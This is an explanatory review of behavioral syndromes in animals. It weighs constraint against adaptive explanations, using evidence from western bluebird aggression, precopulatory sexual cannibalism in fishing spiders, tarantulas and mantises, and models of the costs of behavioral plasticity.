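# Behavioral Syndromes: Adaptive Correlations or Constraints from Limited Plasticity?

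## What behavioral syndromes are and the two explanations for them

A behavioral syndrome is a correlation, across the individuals of a population, between behaviors shown in different situations. In an aggression syndrome, for example, the animals that fight hardest over territory also tend to attack prey fastest or to come out of hiding soonest after a scare. Biologists have found consistent individual differences of this kind in mammals, birds, lizards, fish, mollusks and insects. They disagree about why the correlations exist, which is hard to explain because the correlations often seem to harm the animals.

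Male western bluebirds (*Sialia mexicana*), for example, have to defend scarce nest cavities while also competing for matings and helping to raise young. Duckworth (2006), in *Behavioral correlations across breeding contexts provide a mechanism for a cost of aggression*, experimentally measured males' aggression in more than one of these settings and counted how many of their offspring left the nest. The males that defended their nests most intensely had the fewest. The cause seems to have been their aggression toward rival males rather than nest defense itself. Males that were fierce at the nest were also fierce toward rivals, and those fiercest toward rivals brought less food to their mates during incubation. This disrupted the females' incubation, and fewer chicks fledged. The aggressive males did not make up the loss by fathering more offspring in other males' nests, and Duckworth could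 not say what keeps high aggression in the population.

### Contexts, situations and types

The vocabulary for cases like this comes largely from a short review, *Behavioral syndromes* (Sih, Bell and Johnson, 2004). It defines a context as a functional category of behavior, such as feeding, mating, parental care, contests or defense against predators. A situation is a set of conditions at one point in time, such as the breeding season or the presence of a predator in a pond. An animal can meet several situations within one context. For example, a tadpole that feeds in a pond with fish and later in a pond without them has changed situation but stayed in the feeding context. A syndrome can link behaviors across contexts or across situations.

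An individual's position within a syndrome is its behavioral type, such as more aggressive or less aggressive. A syndrome is a property of a population, so a single bluebird cannot have one, just as a single person cannot have a correlation between height and weight.

Plasticity is the ability of an individual or genotype to change its behavior with the circumstances. Animals can be plastic and still show a behavioral syndrome. Sih and colleagues describe a population in which every individual raises or lowers its aggression to suit the situation, but the rank order stays the same. The animal that is most aggressive in a fight is also the most aggressive at the nest, though it is calmer there. The syndrome implies that each animal's range is limited, so the animal best suited to fighting cannot lower its aggression to the level that would suit parental care. Biologists call it carryover or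 spillover when a tendency that is useful in one context also appears in another, where it does harm.

Syndromes also vary in how many contexts they span. Some studies that Sih and colleagues reviewed found correlations across several contexts, while others found behaviors that were correlated within one context but not outside it. A syndrome also doesn't have to last a lifetime. In young fish that have never met a predator, aggression may be linked to boldness (a readiness to take risks, especially around predators), and the link may disappear after one encounter with a predator.

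### The break with optimal behavior

Behavioral ecology, the study of how behavior serves survival and reproduction under natural conditions, had mostly worked without the idea of behavioral syndromes. Researchers would work out the best behavior for one situation and compare the average animal's behavior with it. This method assumes that an animal can do the best thing in each situation regardless of what it does in others. Sih and colleagues wrote that their field treated behavior as "potentially infinitely plastic", and they proposed to study correlated behaviors as a package. Someone who watches only how male bluebirds feed their mates will see that some are poor providers but miss the explanation, which lies in how those males behave toward rivals.

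Their example from Sih's own work concerns larvae of the streamside salamander. Prey animals that move about more find more food but are more likely to be killed. The standard treatment of this trade-off considered a single situation, in which a predator is near and the animal must divide its time between feeding and hiding. The salamanders also face a conflict between situations, because larvae that were more active than others when no predator was about were also more active in the presence of cues from the sunfish that eat them. Other experiments had linked activity in safe water to faster growth, and activity near sunfish to many deaths. The same habit therefore helps a larva in one pool and harms it in another, and studying either pool alone would not explain why it has a habit that can harm it.

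The new approach also gave more weight to differences between individuals. Behavioral ecologists had tended to ignore these differences and focus on how average behavior changes with the environment. If behavioral types are real, the variation around the average needs its own explanation.

Parts of this were older than 2004. Psychologists had long studied personality in humans, and others had studied its analog in primates, laboratory rodents and farm animals. In 1976 the ethologist Felicity Huntingford reported that male three-spined sticklebacks that were bolder toward predators were also more aggressive toward other sticklebacks. Hers was one of the first studies to document a correlation between behaviors in different contexts. She suggested that gonadal steroids, the hormones of the sex organs, might affect both behaviors. The 2004 review and a longer companion paper, *Behavioral Syndromes*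 (Sih, Bell and colleagues, 2004), turned scattered results like these into a research program. *Insights for Behavioral Ecology from Behavioral Syndromes* (Sih and Bell, 2008) later described that program as a focus on correlations and carryovers among behaviors that researchers had often studied separately.

### Three correlations that are easy to confuse

Suppose a biologist tests a hundred fish once for aggression and once for boldness and finds that the two scores correlate. This phenotypic correlation combines differences between individuals with changes within them. Some fish may be bolder and more aggressive than others on average, but any fish may also become temporarily bolder and more aggressive when hungry, and the biologist may have tested some fish hungry and others fed. Most researchers now use the word "syndrome" only for the correlation between individuals. Hunger could produce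 the phenotypic correlation even if all the fish had the same average behavior and responded to hunger in the same way.

How much of each component ends up in the raw figure depends on the repeatability of the two behaviors, the share of the total variation that lies between individuals. If the repeatabilities are R₁ and R₂, then

r(phenotypic) = r(between) × √(R₁R₂) + r(within) × √((1 − R₁)(1 − R₂)).

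Garamszegi and Herczeg (2012), in *Behavioural syndromes, syndrome deviation and the within- and between-individual components*, work through a case in which both behaviors have a repeatability of 0.5, a realistic value. If the correlation is 0.5 between individuals and 0.1 within them, these contribute 0.25 and 0.05 to a phenotypic correlation of 0.30. The phenotypic correlation is also 0.30 if the two values are swapped, so that there is almost no syndrome and the behaviors vary together mostly because of temporary states such as mood.

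Garamszegi and Herczeg doubt that the obvious remedy, testing each animal several times and separating the components statistically, works well in practice. An animal cannot explore a new place and fight an intruder at the same moment, so the two scores never come from quite the same state, and a fight may still affect the animal when the next test begins. In their simulations, which started with 30 animals tested three times each, the method separated the components poorly at sample sizes that field workers can manage. A later methods paper, *Phenotypic correlations capture between-individual correlations underlying behavioral syndromes*, gives more support to using raw correlations, but also notes that the two levels can differ and lead to opposite conclusions. A single round of tests is therefore weaker evidence for a syndrome than it appears.

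Even a sound correlation between individuals may not be inherited. Lynch and Walsh (1998), in the textbook chapter *Correlations Between Characters*, point out that the environment can make traits vary together. An animal that eats well while it develops, for example, may grow larger in every organ. Good feeding could likewise make an animal both bold and aggressive without any gene linking the two traits. The genetic correlation is the correlation between the inherited parts of two traits, and biologists estimate it by comparing relatives. When they compared full-sibling families of the salamanders, they found that activity with and without sunfish cues was correlated genetically as well as phenotypically. Such estimates can be too high because full siblings share a mother as well as genes. Whether a correlation is inherited matters because selection changes a population only through what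 offspring inherit.

### Constraint or adaptation

The constraint account holds that behaviors are correlated because they share an underlying mechanism. If one gene or hormone affects how readily an animal attacks both rivals and mates, selection cannot easily increase aggression toward rivals without also increasing aggression toward mates. Where this correlated response is harmful, the favored trait may never reach its best value. In its strong form, the claim is that animals would do better without the correlation, which persists because the shared mechanism makes the behaviors hard to separate. The best support for this account comes from the behaviors that look most senseless, such as boldness in front of a predator or a female spider killing her suitors before they can mate with her.

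"Constraint" refers to two different limits here, and writers on the subject often switch between them. One is a limit on how much an individual can adjust its behavior during its life. *Untangling behaviours*, a study of blue tits, uses this sense when it describes hormones or genes that regulate several behaviors at once and so restrict plasticity. The other is a limit on how a population can evolve over generations. In *Behavioral syndromes as evolutionary constraints*, Dochtermann and Dingemanse (2013) collected 35 G matrices (tables of the inherited variances and covariances of a set of traits) from 15 studies of animals including water fleas, great tits and dogs. They calculated that genetic correlations among behaviors reduce a population's ability to respond to selection by about 33 percent on average, compared with behaviors that are inherited independently. This is an average over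 every direction in which selection might act. A population in which bold animals are also aggressive will respond slowly to selection for bold, placid animals, but the correlation does not hinder its response if selection favors boldness and aggression together.

The adaptive account starts from that last possibility, that the combination of traits is itself beneficial. Some biologists who study stress in animals describe "proactive" individuals, which are bold, aggressive and quick to form routines, and "reactive" ones, which attend closely to their surroundings and adjust to changes. Each set of traits may form a coherent way of coping, so that an animal with a mix of the two would do worse than either type. If so, selection produced the correlation and still maintains it. Defenders of this view could add that genetic correlations can change. Artificial selection on tiny parts of the fruit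 fly's wing has altered proportions that seemed tightly integrated. And where one gene produces a harmful pairing of behaviors, selection should favor other genes that modify its effects until the pairing disappears. On this reasoning, a correlation that has lasted has probably done so because it is beneficial.

The adaptive account can also predict which behaviors should go together. Bergmüller and Taborsky (2007), in *Adaptive behavioural syndromes due to strategic niche specialization*, studied a cichlid fish, *Neolamprologus pulcher*, whose helpers assist a breeding pair. They reasoned that helpers specialize in different kinds of help, and so predicted that more exploratory helpers would defend the territory more, and that exploration and defense would both go with less work on upkeep. A shared "activity" mechanism would give no reason to expect the negative relationship with upkeep.

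Sih and colleagues drew more general predictions from the two accounts. If a constraint links boldness and aggression, the correlation should be difficult to break and should have the same sign in every population of the species. Differences between populations should also run in the same direction as differences within them. If bolder fish are more aggressive within each lake, the lake with the boldest fish on average should also have the most aggressive. A population that had become bolder but less aggressive would show that something had separated the two traits. If the correlation is an adaptation, it should change with the environment, strong where the combination is advantageous and weak or absent where it is not.

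A correlation that varies among populations is more informative than one that is the same everywhere. A uniform correlation fits a constraint, but it fits an adaptation just as well if selection has favored the same combination in every place biologists have looked. Comparisons among stickleback populations have relied heavily on such variation. Dochtermann and Dingemanse, however, treat it as evidence against only a long-term constraint, because a correlation that can disappear over many generations may still slow a population's response over the next few. They add that the effects of a single gene can differ between environments, so a correlation could vary from lake to lake even if the same gene underlies it everywhere.

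### How both can be true

The two accounts partly answer different questions. *Why behavioural syndromes exist*, a bachelor's thesis by Wijnhorst (2017) that reviews the debate, notes that the constraint account is mainly about mechanism, or how the correlation works in a living animal, while the adaptive account is mainly about how it evolved. Huntingford proposed both kinds of explanation for her sticklebacks. Besides her suggestion about hormones, she speculated, according to Wijnhorst, that boldness and aggression belong together in the breeding season, when neighboring sticklebacks may eat the eggs or young and so pose much the same threat as a predator. Both ideas could be right, since selection may have favored a hormone that raises boldness and aggression together.

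A genetic correlation can come from pleiotropy, in which one gene affects two or more traits, or from linkage disequilibrium, a statistical association between variants of different genes. Selection can create linkage disequilibrium. If bold, aggressive animals leave the most young for many generations, variants for boldness and variants for aggression come to occur in the same individuals more often than expected by chance. If the environment then changes, this association, though it arose as an adaptation, will constrain the population until recombination, the reshuffling of genes in each generation, breaks it down. Dochtermann and Dingemanse expect such associations to erode quickly and pleiotropic ones to last much longer, because undoing pleiotropy requires new molecular changes. They propose distinguishing the two by breeding against the correlation, for example by selecting animals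 that are highly aggressive but very shy.

The bluebirds may have this kind of mixed history. *Macho Birds vs Gentle Dads* (Schardt 2008) describes a study, co-authored by Duckworth, of bluebirds returning to parts of Montana that they had lost to logging and farming. Aggressive males were the first to settle a new area. Less aggressive males, which spent more time on their young, bred better in the long run, and aggression fell rapidly over five generations. Wijnhorst relates the idea that this sequence is old, because the birds once depended on clearings that forest fires opened unpredictably, and only aggressive males could claim them. This would explain why aggressive types exist, but not why a male that already holds a cavity keeps fighting when he could be feeding his mate. Explaining that still requires either a mechanism he cannot switch off or a benefit that nobody has yet measured.

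## Aggression carried over from feeding to mating in spiders

In some spiders, a female may kill and eat a courting male before he has passed on any sperm. This behavior, called precopulatory sexual cannibalism, is harder to explain than the better-known practice of eating a male during or after mating. A virgin that kills a male gets a meal but no sperm. If no other male comes along, or if she kills him too, she dies without offspring, a greater loss than that of Duckworth's aggressive bluebirds, which lost some of their chicks. The behavior has become one of the best-known proposed cases of carryover, and biologists have tested the idea in several species with conflicting results.

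### Food, or a habit left over from youth

The most widely discussed explanation for the killing is the adaptive foraging hypothesis, which Newman and Elgar set out in 1991 as an economic model. In the model, an adult female weighs a male's value as a meal against his value as a mate. Eating him can benefit even a virgin if she is hungry and other males are easy to find. Females should therefore attack most when prey is scarce and males are plentiful, and those that eat males should lay more eggs.

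Arnqvist and Henriksson (1997), in *Sexual cannibalism in the fishing spider*, tested this model on *Dolomedes fimbriatus*, a semi-aquatic European species. They kept adult females on different diets in the laboratory and introduced males to them. The results supported only one of the model's assumptions and none of its five predictions. A female's behavior toward a courting male did not depend on how well she had eaten, whether she had already mated, the size of either spider, or how late in the season they met. Many females stayed unmated despite plenty of opportunities. Johnson (2003), in *Pre-copulatory Sexual Cannibalism in Fishing Spiders*, a dissertation on a North American relative, reports that some virgins in Arnqvist and Henriksson's experiment attacked every male they met and so produced no young.

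In 1992 Arnqvist had reported that females of this species killed the male in 6.6 percent of 76 attacks, and he had suggested that the killing might be an adaptive strategy. The new result changed his mind, and he and Henriksson argued that the killing does not benefit the adult female. Their alternative, which later writers call the aggressive spillover hypothesis, explains it by the advantages of aggression in juveniles. Young spiders are often short of food, so a female that attacks quickly and indiscriminately eats more than a cautious one, and at that age she has no mates to lose. A female fishing spider stops growing at her final molt, so what she eats as a juvenile determines her adult size, and larger females lay more eggs.

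A female spider's aggression becomes a problem when she matures and males begin to court her. If the genes that made her quick to attack when young still affect her as an adult, she cannot stop being aggressive, so she attacks the males too and may never mate. Selection can still favor voracious females as long as the extra eggs they lay outnumber, on average, the eggs lost because some of them never mate.

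Arnqvist and Henriksson allowed for two links, either or both of which might operate. A female's aggression as a juvenile might be tied genetically to her aggression as an adult, or her aggression toward other species might be tied to her aggression toward her own species. The first link could exist without the second, since a female could stay as aggressive as she was when young and still treat a male differently from a cricket. In both cases, this is a constraint explanation, because killing males has no benefit of its own and persists because it is linked to useful aggression.

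### Sixty fishing spiders from youth to egg laying

The hypothesis implies a chain of correlations, which Johnson and Sih (2005) measured in the North American species in *Precopulatory sexual cannibalism in fishing spiders (Dolomedes triton)*. They followed 60 females from four to six weeks before maturity until death, about five to six months. Twice a week they put a cricket on the water 30 centimeters in front of each female and timed how long she took to attack it. They scored females that attacked faster, on average over many trials, as more voracious. They removed any cricket still alive after half an hour, so a slow female went hungry until the next trial, as she would in a pond.

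Once a female had matured, they gave her a courting male for 90 minutes, four times a week, and timed her attacks on him in the same way. In the first five meetings, they separated any pair that began to mate so they could see how the same virgin treated several males. They also startled each female twice a week by tapping her abdomen with a prod. Fishing spiders respond by diving and clinging to something underwater, where they probably lose chances to hunt. Johnson and Sih counted a female as bold if she spent little of the next half hour submerged.

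Females attacked the male before mating in 32 percent of the courtship trials, and they killed him in 46 percent of those attacks. The correlations all ran in the direction that the hypothesis predicts:

| Traits compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Juvenile voracity and juvenile feeding success | 0.92 |
| Juvenile feeding success and adult size | 0.23 |
| Adult size and number of offspring | 0.50 |
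| Adult voracity and adult feeding success | 0.92 |
| Adult feeding success and egg sac mass | 0.30 |
| Egg sac mass and number of offspring | 0.72 |
| Juvenile voracity and adult voracity | 0.38 |
| Juvenile voracity and attacks on males | 0.35 |
| Adult voracity and attacks on males | 0.39 |
| Boldness and voracity toward prey | 0.32 |
| Boldness and attacks on males | 0.24 |

Voracity seems to increase the number of offspring only modestly, and less than the correlations first suggest. The two correlations of 0.92 are nearly automatic, because Johnson and Sih measured voracity and feeding success in the same half-hour trials, and a spider that attacks sooner is more likely to eat before the trial ends. The original hypothesis depends most on the link between juvenile feeding and adult size, which is the weakest in the table. It is significant (p = 0.049) only in a one-tailed test, which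 looks for an effect only in the predicted direction. If juvenile voracity raises the number of offspring only through adult size, the three correlations multiply to about 0.11. The route through adult feeding, which Johnson and Sih added to the hypothesis, gives about 0.20.

The evidence that voracity carries over into mating is firmer. Females that were quick to attack crickets were also quick to attack males, and a female's adult voracity predicted her attacks on males even after Johnson and Sih controlled for her juvenile voracity. Juvenile voracity predicted these attacks less well once they controlled for adult voracity. A female's current readiness to attack therefore seems to matter more than a habit formed in youth, although fishing spiders take two years to mature and Johnson and Sih tested juveniles only in their last few weeks before maturity. The strongest of these correlations,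 0.39, accounts for only about 15 percent of the variation in attacks on males.

Johnson and Sih compared individual wild-caught females rather than families, so they could not tell whether the correlations were inherited. They left heritability and the search for shared genes or hormones for future work.

They found little support for the foraging model. The number of males a female had eaten, from none to four, did not predict how many offspring she had, and well-fed females attacked males, if anything, slightly more often than thin ones. Johnson's dissertation reports more mixed results for the same species. How often females attacked depended on the supply of males but not of food, and eating a male increased their fecundity. They did not preferentially attack small males over large ones. Johnson concluded that a single hypothesis will rarely explain precopulatory cannibalism, even within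 one species.

### Species in which the link is missing

If one mechanism drives every kind of attack, females that are more aggressive toward prey and rivals should also be more aggressive toward males. In *Mate quality, not aggressive spillover, explains sexual cannibalism in a size-dimorphic spider*, Kralj-Fišer, Schneider and colleagues (2012) tested this in *Nephilengys livida*, a species whose males damage their genitals during mating and leave them behind as a plug. They repeatedly tested females for aggression toward other females, speed of attack on prey, activity and boldness, and then staged matings. Females that were more aggressive toward other females also attacked prey sooner and were more active, so the species does have an aggression syndrome. But these females were no more likely than others to attack a male.

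Females attacked and ate the less aggressive males more often. Kralj-Fišer and colleagues interpret this as mate choice, in which a female gets rid of a low-quality suitor. The link between females' aggression toward prey and toward rivals did not extend to mates, and this result is more damaging to the constraint account. It suggests that a shared mechanism for aggression need not affect every context in which a female can be aggressive.

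The most direct challenge to Arnqvist and Henriksson's hypothesis came from a study of *Dolomedes fimbriatus*, the species on which they had based it. In *Mate choice and sexual size dimorphism, not personality, explain female aggression*, Lokovšek, Kuntner and colleagues (2016) found that females differed consistently in how voraciously they attacked prey. A female's voracity did not correlate with her aggression toward males, which depended on her size relative to the male's. Arnqvist and Henriksson had found no effect of the size of either sex. The two studies also seem to describe different behavior, because females in the later one commonly attacked males during or after copulation rather than before it. By then a female has probably received some sperm, so she runs less risk of leaving her eggs unfertilized, the risk that made attacks before copulation puzzling.

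The same difficulty affects a test on the Mediterranean black widow, *Latrodectus tredecimguttatus*. In *Body Size, Not Personality, Explains Both Male Mating Success and Sexual Cannibalism*, Golobinek, Gregorič and Kralj-Fišer (2021) raised the spiders in the laboratory, twice scored how fast 54 females reacted to, wrapped and bit a mealworm, and then staged 30 mating trials. Females differed consistently in voracity (repeatability 0.34), but the more voracious ones were no more aggressive toward mates and no more likely to eat them. Every killing took place while the male was inserting his sperm-bearing organ. Golobinek and colleagues reject the spillover hypothesis for this species. Their results support that conclusion for killings during mating, but the hypothesis was meant to explain why virgins kill males that have not yet mated with them.

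With 30 pairs, a true correlation as strong as the 0.39 in *Dolomedes triton* would reach significance only a little more than half the time. Two voracity tests per female give an imprecise measure of the trait, which lowers the odds further. The positive findings need caution as well, because only 20 of the males mated and nine of them died. Golobinek and colleagues report that females with smaller abdomens killed more often, as did females paired with males that were short relative to them. The first result suggests hunger or poor condition, while the second suggests that small males are easy to catch or unwelcome as mates.

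In *Effects of male and female personality on sexual cannibalism*, Pollo, Burke and Holwell tested the link between feeding and mating aggression outside spiders, in the Springbok mantis (*Miomantis caffra*), whose females regularly attack approaching males. They collected juveniles from an introduced population in Auckland, New Zealand. They gave each of 35 females two anesthetized flies every weekday, before and after her final molt, and timed the first capture. They then left each female with a male for up to 48 hours. The male and female interacted in 18 of the 35 pairs, and in 13 of those the female ate the male before mating.

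Females that had been aggressive as juveniles were no more likely to do this. Only age predicted the killing, with older females killing less often. A more basic problem for the hypothesis is that these mantises hardly differed consistently in aggression, so there was little to carry over. The repeatability of juvenile aggression was only 0.09, adults showed no consistent differences, and a female's score before her last molt was unrelated to her score after it. The anesthetized flies woke up at different speeds, which may have added noise to these scores.

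Two things also limit what the experiment can show about spillover. First, Pollo and colleagues fed all the females nearly the same amount, regardless of how slowly they hunted, so the more voracious females could not grow larger by eating more. Second, a female Springbok mantis can produce young without mating, so she loses little by killing a suitor. They suggest that this may have allowed the whole species to become highly aggressive. A related mantis in New Zealand that cannot reproduce without mating is less aggressive on average. If Pollo and colleagues are right, the species became this aggressive because females lose little by killing suitors, which fits the adaptive account. Even the mildest females would then also attack readily enough to hide any differences between them.

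### The Iberian tarantula

Biologists in Spain have studied the Iberian tarantula (*Lycosa hispanica*, formerly *L. tarantula*) from both sides of the argument. It is a burrowing wolf spider whose males walk from burrow to burrow in search of females. For *Sexual Cannibalism* (2008), Rabaneda-Bueno, Rodríguez-Gironés and colleagues worked in the field because laboratory cages may exaggerate cannibalism. Caged males cannot escape, and females on a laboratory diet may lack nutrients they would find in the wild. The team settled 72 virgin females in artificial burrows in nine fenced plots and released small, moderate or large numbers of males.

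A third of the 72 female Iberian tarantulas ate at least one male, and in 28 of 29 cases they did so before mating with him. Most of these females had already mated with another male, and only six killed a male while still virgins. Among cannibals that mated at some point, the rate of killing was 3.4 times higher after the first mating than before it. Females also killed more often where males were more plentiful, even after Rabaneda-Bueno and colleagues allowed for the greater number of encounters. Females therefore seem to kill more readily when losing a male is less likely to leave them unmated.

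A second field experiment measured how eating a male affected a female's reproduction. Natural prey was abundant, and every female killed a male, but the researchers immediately took the body away from half of them. The females that kept the body made egg sacs that were 40 percent heavier, with 30 percent more spiderlings, and their eggs hatched about 15 days sooner. Hatching earlier let the young grow larger by the end of the season. The researchers then paired spiderlings in dishes, one from a mother that had eaten a male and one from a mother that had not. One ate the other in 17 of 31 dishes, and in about three-quarters of those cases the eater was the cannibal's offspring.

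Because the researchers chose at random which females kept the male, the gain cannot reflect the general vigor of voracious females. A correlational study such as Johnson and Sih's cannot exclude this confounding factor. The experiment is also evidence against a premise of the original spillover argument, that adult females gain little from eating males. Rabaneda-Bueno and colleagues concluded that the cannibalism is mainly an adaptive way of foraging and that spillover is at most a minor part of it. They could not rule out spillover entirely, because three of the six virgins that killed a male never mated, as they lived in the plots with the fewest males. These virgins might have matured early and been able to wait for another male, but the researchers found no sign of this. It remained possible that their aggression was misdirected, carried over from hunting or from defending the burrow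 against other females.

Several of the same researchers later found more evidence of spillover. For *Does Female Personality Determine Mate Choice Through Sexual Cannibalism?* (Rabaneda-Bueno, Aguado and colleagues, 2014), they let 80 females eat as much as they wanted and measured each one's voracity by how fast she gained weight. Senior author Jordi Moya-Laraño told Scientific American that the few females that killed one male after another were also the ones that had grown fastest. These females killed large, healthy males as often as scrawny ones. The more docile females, according to Live Science's *Food vs. Sex*, attacked inferior males and preferred to mate with superior ones. Mate choice or foraging may therefore explain most cannibalism in this species, while spillover may explain it in a few especially voracious females.

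### A simulated contest between two kinds of female

If most females in a population can wait until they have mated before attacking males, it is unclear why the others do not disappear. *Model and Data Concur and Explain the Coexistence of Two Very Distinct Animal Behavioral Types* (Moya-Laraño, Rabaneda-Bueno and colleagues, 2020) addresses this question with a computer simulation based on measurements of the Iberian tarantula. Some females follow the spillover strategy and attack both prey and males, whether or not they have mated. Others follow a strategy called "mate first and cannibalize later". In the simulation, a single gene determines which strategy a female follows, and males carry the gene without showing any effect.

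In each generation of a simulation by Moya-Laraño and colleagues, 500 males and 500 females mature and meet at random, day by day, through the mating season. Spillover females eat more, grow larger and so produce more young, but fewer of these females survive the juvenile stage, and they may kill males they need for mating. A female that is alive and mated at the end of the season contributes young to the next generation. The researchers ran the simulation in a poor environment, with little food and few encounters between the sexes, and in a rich one. In each, they varied the survival of spillover juveniles relative to the others.

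In the classic form that Arnqvist and Henriksson described, the spillover strategy always died out, falling from half of the gene copies in the population to none within 4 to 66 generations. It still died out when females could turn food eaten in adulthood into extra eggs.

Moya-Laraño and colleagues then shortened the spillover females' time to maturity by 30 percent, because a juvenile that eats more might mature sooner as well as grow larger. These females did much better than before. When the spillover gene was recessive, it took over the population in four of ten combinations of conditions, three of them in the rich environment. When the gene was dominant, the two kinds of female coexisted in three combinations until the simulation stopped after 20,000 generations.

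Early females do well because they meet males while males are still plentiful. They also kill some, which leaves fewer for the females that mature later. The two kinds can coexist because this advantage shrinks as the early, aggressive females become common. They then kill so many males that it becomes better for a female to be patient and spare the few she meets, since this improves her chance of mating. In the run that Moya-Laraño and colleagues examined closely, the share of patient females that mated rose from about 5 to about 8 percent when the aggressive ones were near their peak.

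The early spillover strategy was still the weaker competitor overall. As a rare mutation among patient females, it spread only when the environment was rich, its juveniles survived as well as the simulation allowed, and the gene was dominant. Patient females could invade a population of early spillover females under many conditions. Early spillover did best where males and females met often, which may be why the idea arose from fishing spiders, whose females move about on ponds instead of staying at a burrow.

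Arnqvist and Henriksson had supposed that larger size and more eggs make up for the lost matings. In the simulation these benefits were not enough, and the outcome depended on the timing of maturity. But the simulation does not rule out classic spillover as a pure constraint, because it includes patient females from the start. If a species has never had the genetic variation to produce females that wait, voracious females do not have to outcompete them, and spillover could persist.

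Waiting may be difficult. Moya-Laraño and colleagues point out that a female can avoid attacking males either by recognizing them and treating them differently from prey, or by becoming less aggressive toward everything until she has mated, which means eating less when she needs food for eggs. They credit Nancy Kreiter with the observation that newly mature *Dolomedes triton* females are mild for a few days and then become aggressive again whether or not they have mated, which suggests that the second method is rigid in this species. Any disadvantage of keeping behavior flexible would also favor the spillover females over those that wait.

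### Two strategies in a wild population?

To see whether both kinds of female occur in nature, Moya-Laraño and colleagues reexamined a 2006 field experiment in which they had given 80 females unlimited natural prey and offered them a total of 199 males, one at a time. Half of the females received males only until they first mated, and the other half received three more males afterward. The 80 females appear to be the same as in the 2014 study, so the two papers should not count as independent evidence.

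Females that matured earlier gained weight faster between maturity and first mating. Those that gained weight had matured 20 days earlier than those that lost it, close to the 17-day difference between the two strategies in the simulation. The early females were in better condition when they matured, so hunger does not explain their faster weight gain. Some of the late females seemed to almost stop feeding while they waited for a mate. After mating they fed much faster and were more likely to kill the males that came next. Females that had killed a male before their first mating fed at about the same rate before and after mating, as spillover would predict.

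The pattern is suggestive, but it is based on few animals and a biased measure. Only eight of the 80 females killed a male before mating. Moya-Laraño and colleagues measured flexibility as a female's rate of weight gain after mating minus her rate before it, so a female with a low rate beforehand will tend to score high even if that low rate was partly due to chance. The maturity dates are also inconclusive. They link early maturity to fast weight gain, but the 2008 field plots showed no connection between early maturity and killing as a virgin. The field analysis also had only a handful of females that killed as virgins, so neither result is strong enough to overturn the other.

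### What would show an overall cost

Golobinek and colleagues note that several species show a correlation between voracity and cannibalism, among them *Dolomedes triton*, the Iberian tarantula and the garden spider *Argiope aurantia*, but that evidence of harm is lacking. A virgin that kills her only suitor obviously does badly in the mating context. Whether her type does badly over a lifetime depends on the rest of her life, and a simple product is enough to show what biologists would have to measure. Compared with docile females, let *s* be the voracious females' chance of surviving to adulthood, *m* their chance of mating once there, and *f* the number of young they produce if they mate. Voracity pays overall when

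s × m × f > 1.

If voracious females produce 10 percent more young when they mate and survive as well as docile females, they do better as long as their chance of mating is at least 91 percent of a docile female's. If only 70 of them survive for every 100 docile females that do, they need 43 percent more young to break even, even if they are just as likely to mate. The classic spillover females in the simulation had roughly this problem, and early maturity helped them by raising *m*.

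The experiments so far cover only parts of this product. Johnson and Sih estimated something like *f*, but they counted offspring only for the 32 females that hatched an egg sac, which excludes any female that failed to hatch one because she had attacked her suitors. They also interrupted the early matings and kept the spiders in tubs, away from predators, so *m* and *s* can't be estimated from their data. They left open whether there is a cost to fertility. Arnqvist and Henriksson reported costs of cannibalism in a wild population, but this does not establish a net loss over the female's whole life. An adequate study would follow marked females of known voracity from youth in the wild, at natural numbers of males and predators, and would count those that die before reproducing or never mate as having no young.

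Even that count would compare voracious females only with docile ones. The constraint account also claims that both do worse than a female that is fierce toward prey but spares her suitors until she has sperm. Voracious females could far outdo docile ones and still have fewer offspring than they would if they spared those suitors. A field experiment could estimate this loss by assigning females to treatments at random, as the 2008 study did when it let only some females keep their prey. Researchers would use a barrier or a distraction to keep the male alive during mating for a random half of the voracious virgins, and leave the other half to treat their suitors as they liked. The difference in lifetime offspring between the two groups would measure the loss. If it were close to zero because most females that kill one male soon meet another, selection would do little to separate the two behaviors.

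## Why animals do not adjust each behavior separately

To be aggressive toward prey but spare her suitors, a female spider would have to change her behavior sharply whenever a male approached and change it back when he left. Behavioral ecologists used to assume that animals could make such changes whenever they were beneficial. Biologists who study plasticity in both bodies and behavior have been more skeptical, and they have identified several reasons why limited flexibility might be best for an organism.

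### Costs and limits

DeWitt, Sih and Wilson (1998), in *Costs and limits of phenotypic plasticity*, sorted these reasons into costs and limits. A cost makes a plastic organism do worse than a fixed one even when both have the same trait. A limit prevents a plastic organism from getting as close to the best trait as a fixed one could.

Two disadvantages of plasticity apply readily to behavior. An animal has to maintain the senses and nerve circuits that allow it to switch behaviors, even if conditions never change. It also has to find out what the conditions are, which takes time and can be dangerous, as when a tadpole leaves cover to learn whether a fish is near.

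Flexibility has limits even if it uses no extra resources. Cues can mislead an animal into switching at the wrong moment. Switching can also be slow, so the animal begins each new situation with the behavior that suited the last one. Finally, a flexible animal may not reach the same extremes as a specialized one. For example, a male that can be both fierce and gentle may never be quite as fierce as one that is always fierce.

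An animal can stop attacking within seconds, but a prey animal that has grown a defensive spine may be unable to lose it after the predators leave. Sih and colleagues place behavioral syndromes between these extremes of flexibility, perhaps closer to the spine. They argue that genes and early conditions set an animal's behavioral type, and that the animal may then be able to change its behavior only slowly and within limits.

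### How good a cue has to be

A simple example shows how much an unreliable cue matters. Suppose an animal is equally often in a contest and at its nest. The best level of aggression is 1 in a contest and 0 at the nest, and the animal's loss is the squared distance from the best level. An animal with a fixed level x loses (1 − x)² in contests and x² at the nest. Its average loss is lowest at x = 0.5, where it is 0.25.

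Now suppose the animal has a cue, such as a call or a smell, that indicates the right context with probability q. When the cue indicates a contest, the animal will be wrong some of the time if it attacks at full strength. Its best level is therefore q, and its expected loss is

q(1 − q)² + (1 − q)q² = q(1 − q).

When the cue indicates the nest, the best level is 1 − q and the loss is the same. The cue therefore reduces the animal's loss by 0.25 − q(1 − q), which equals (q − 0.5)². Flexibility benefits the animal only if being flexible causes a loss smaller than this reduction.

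| How often the cue is right | Best levels (contest, nest) | Loss at the best levels | Loss if the animal always trusts the cue fully | Highest cost worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| 75% | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 90% | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 100% | 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

If the cue is right nine times in ten, flexibility is worthwhile even if it adds a loss of up to 0.16, almost two-thirds of what the animal would lose by staying fixed. If the cue is right six times in ten, an added loss of just over 0.01 makes flexibility worse than staying fixed. An animal that always fully trusts its cue does worse than a fixed one whenever the cue is right less than three-quarters of the time.

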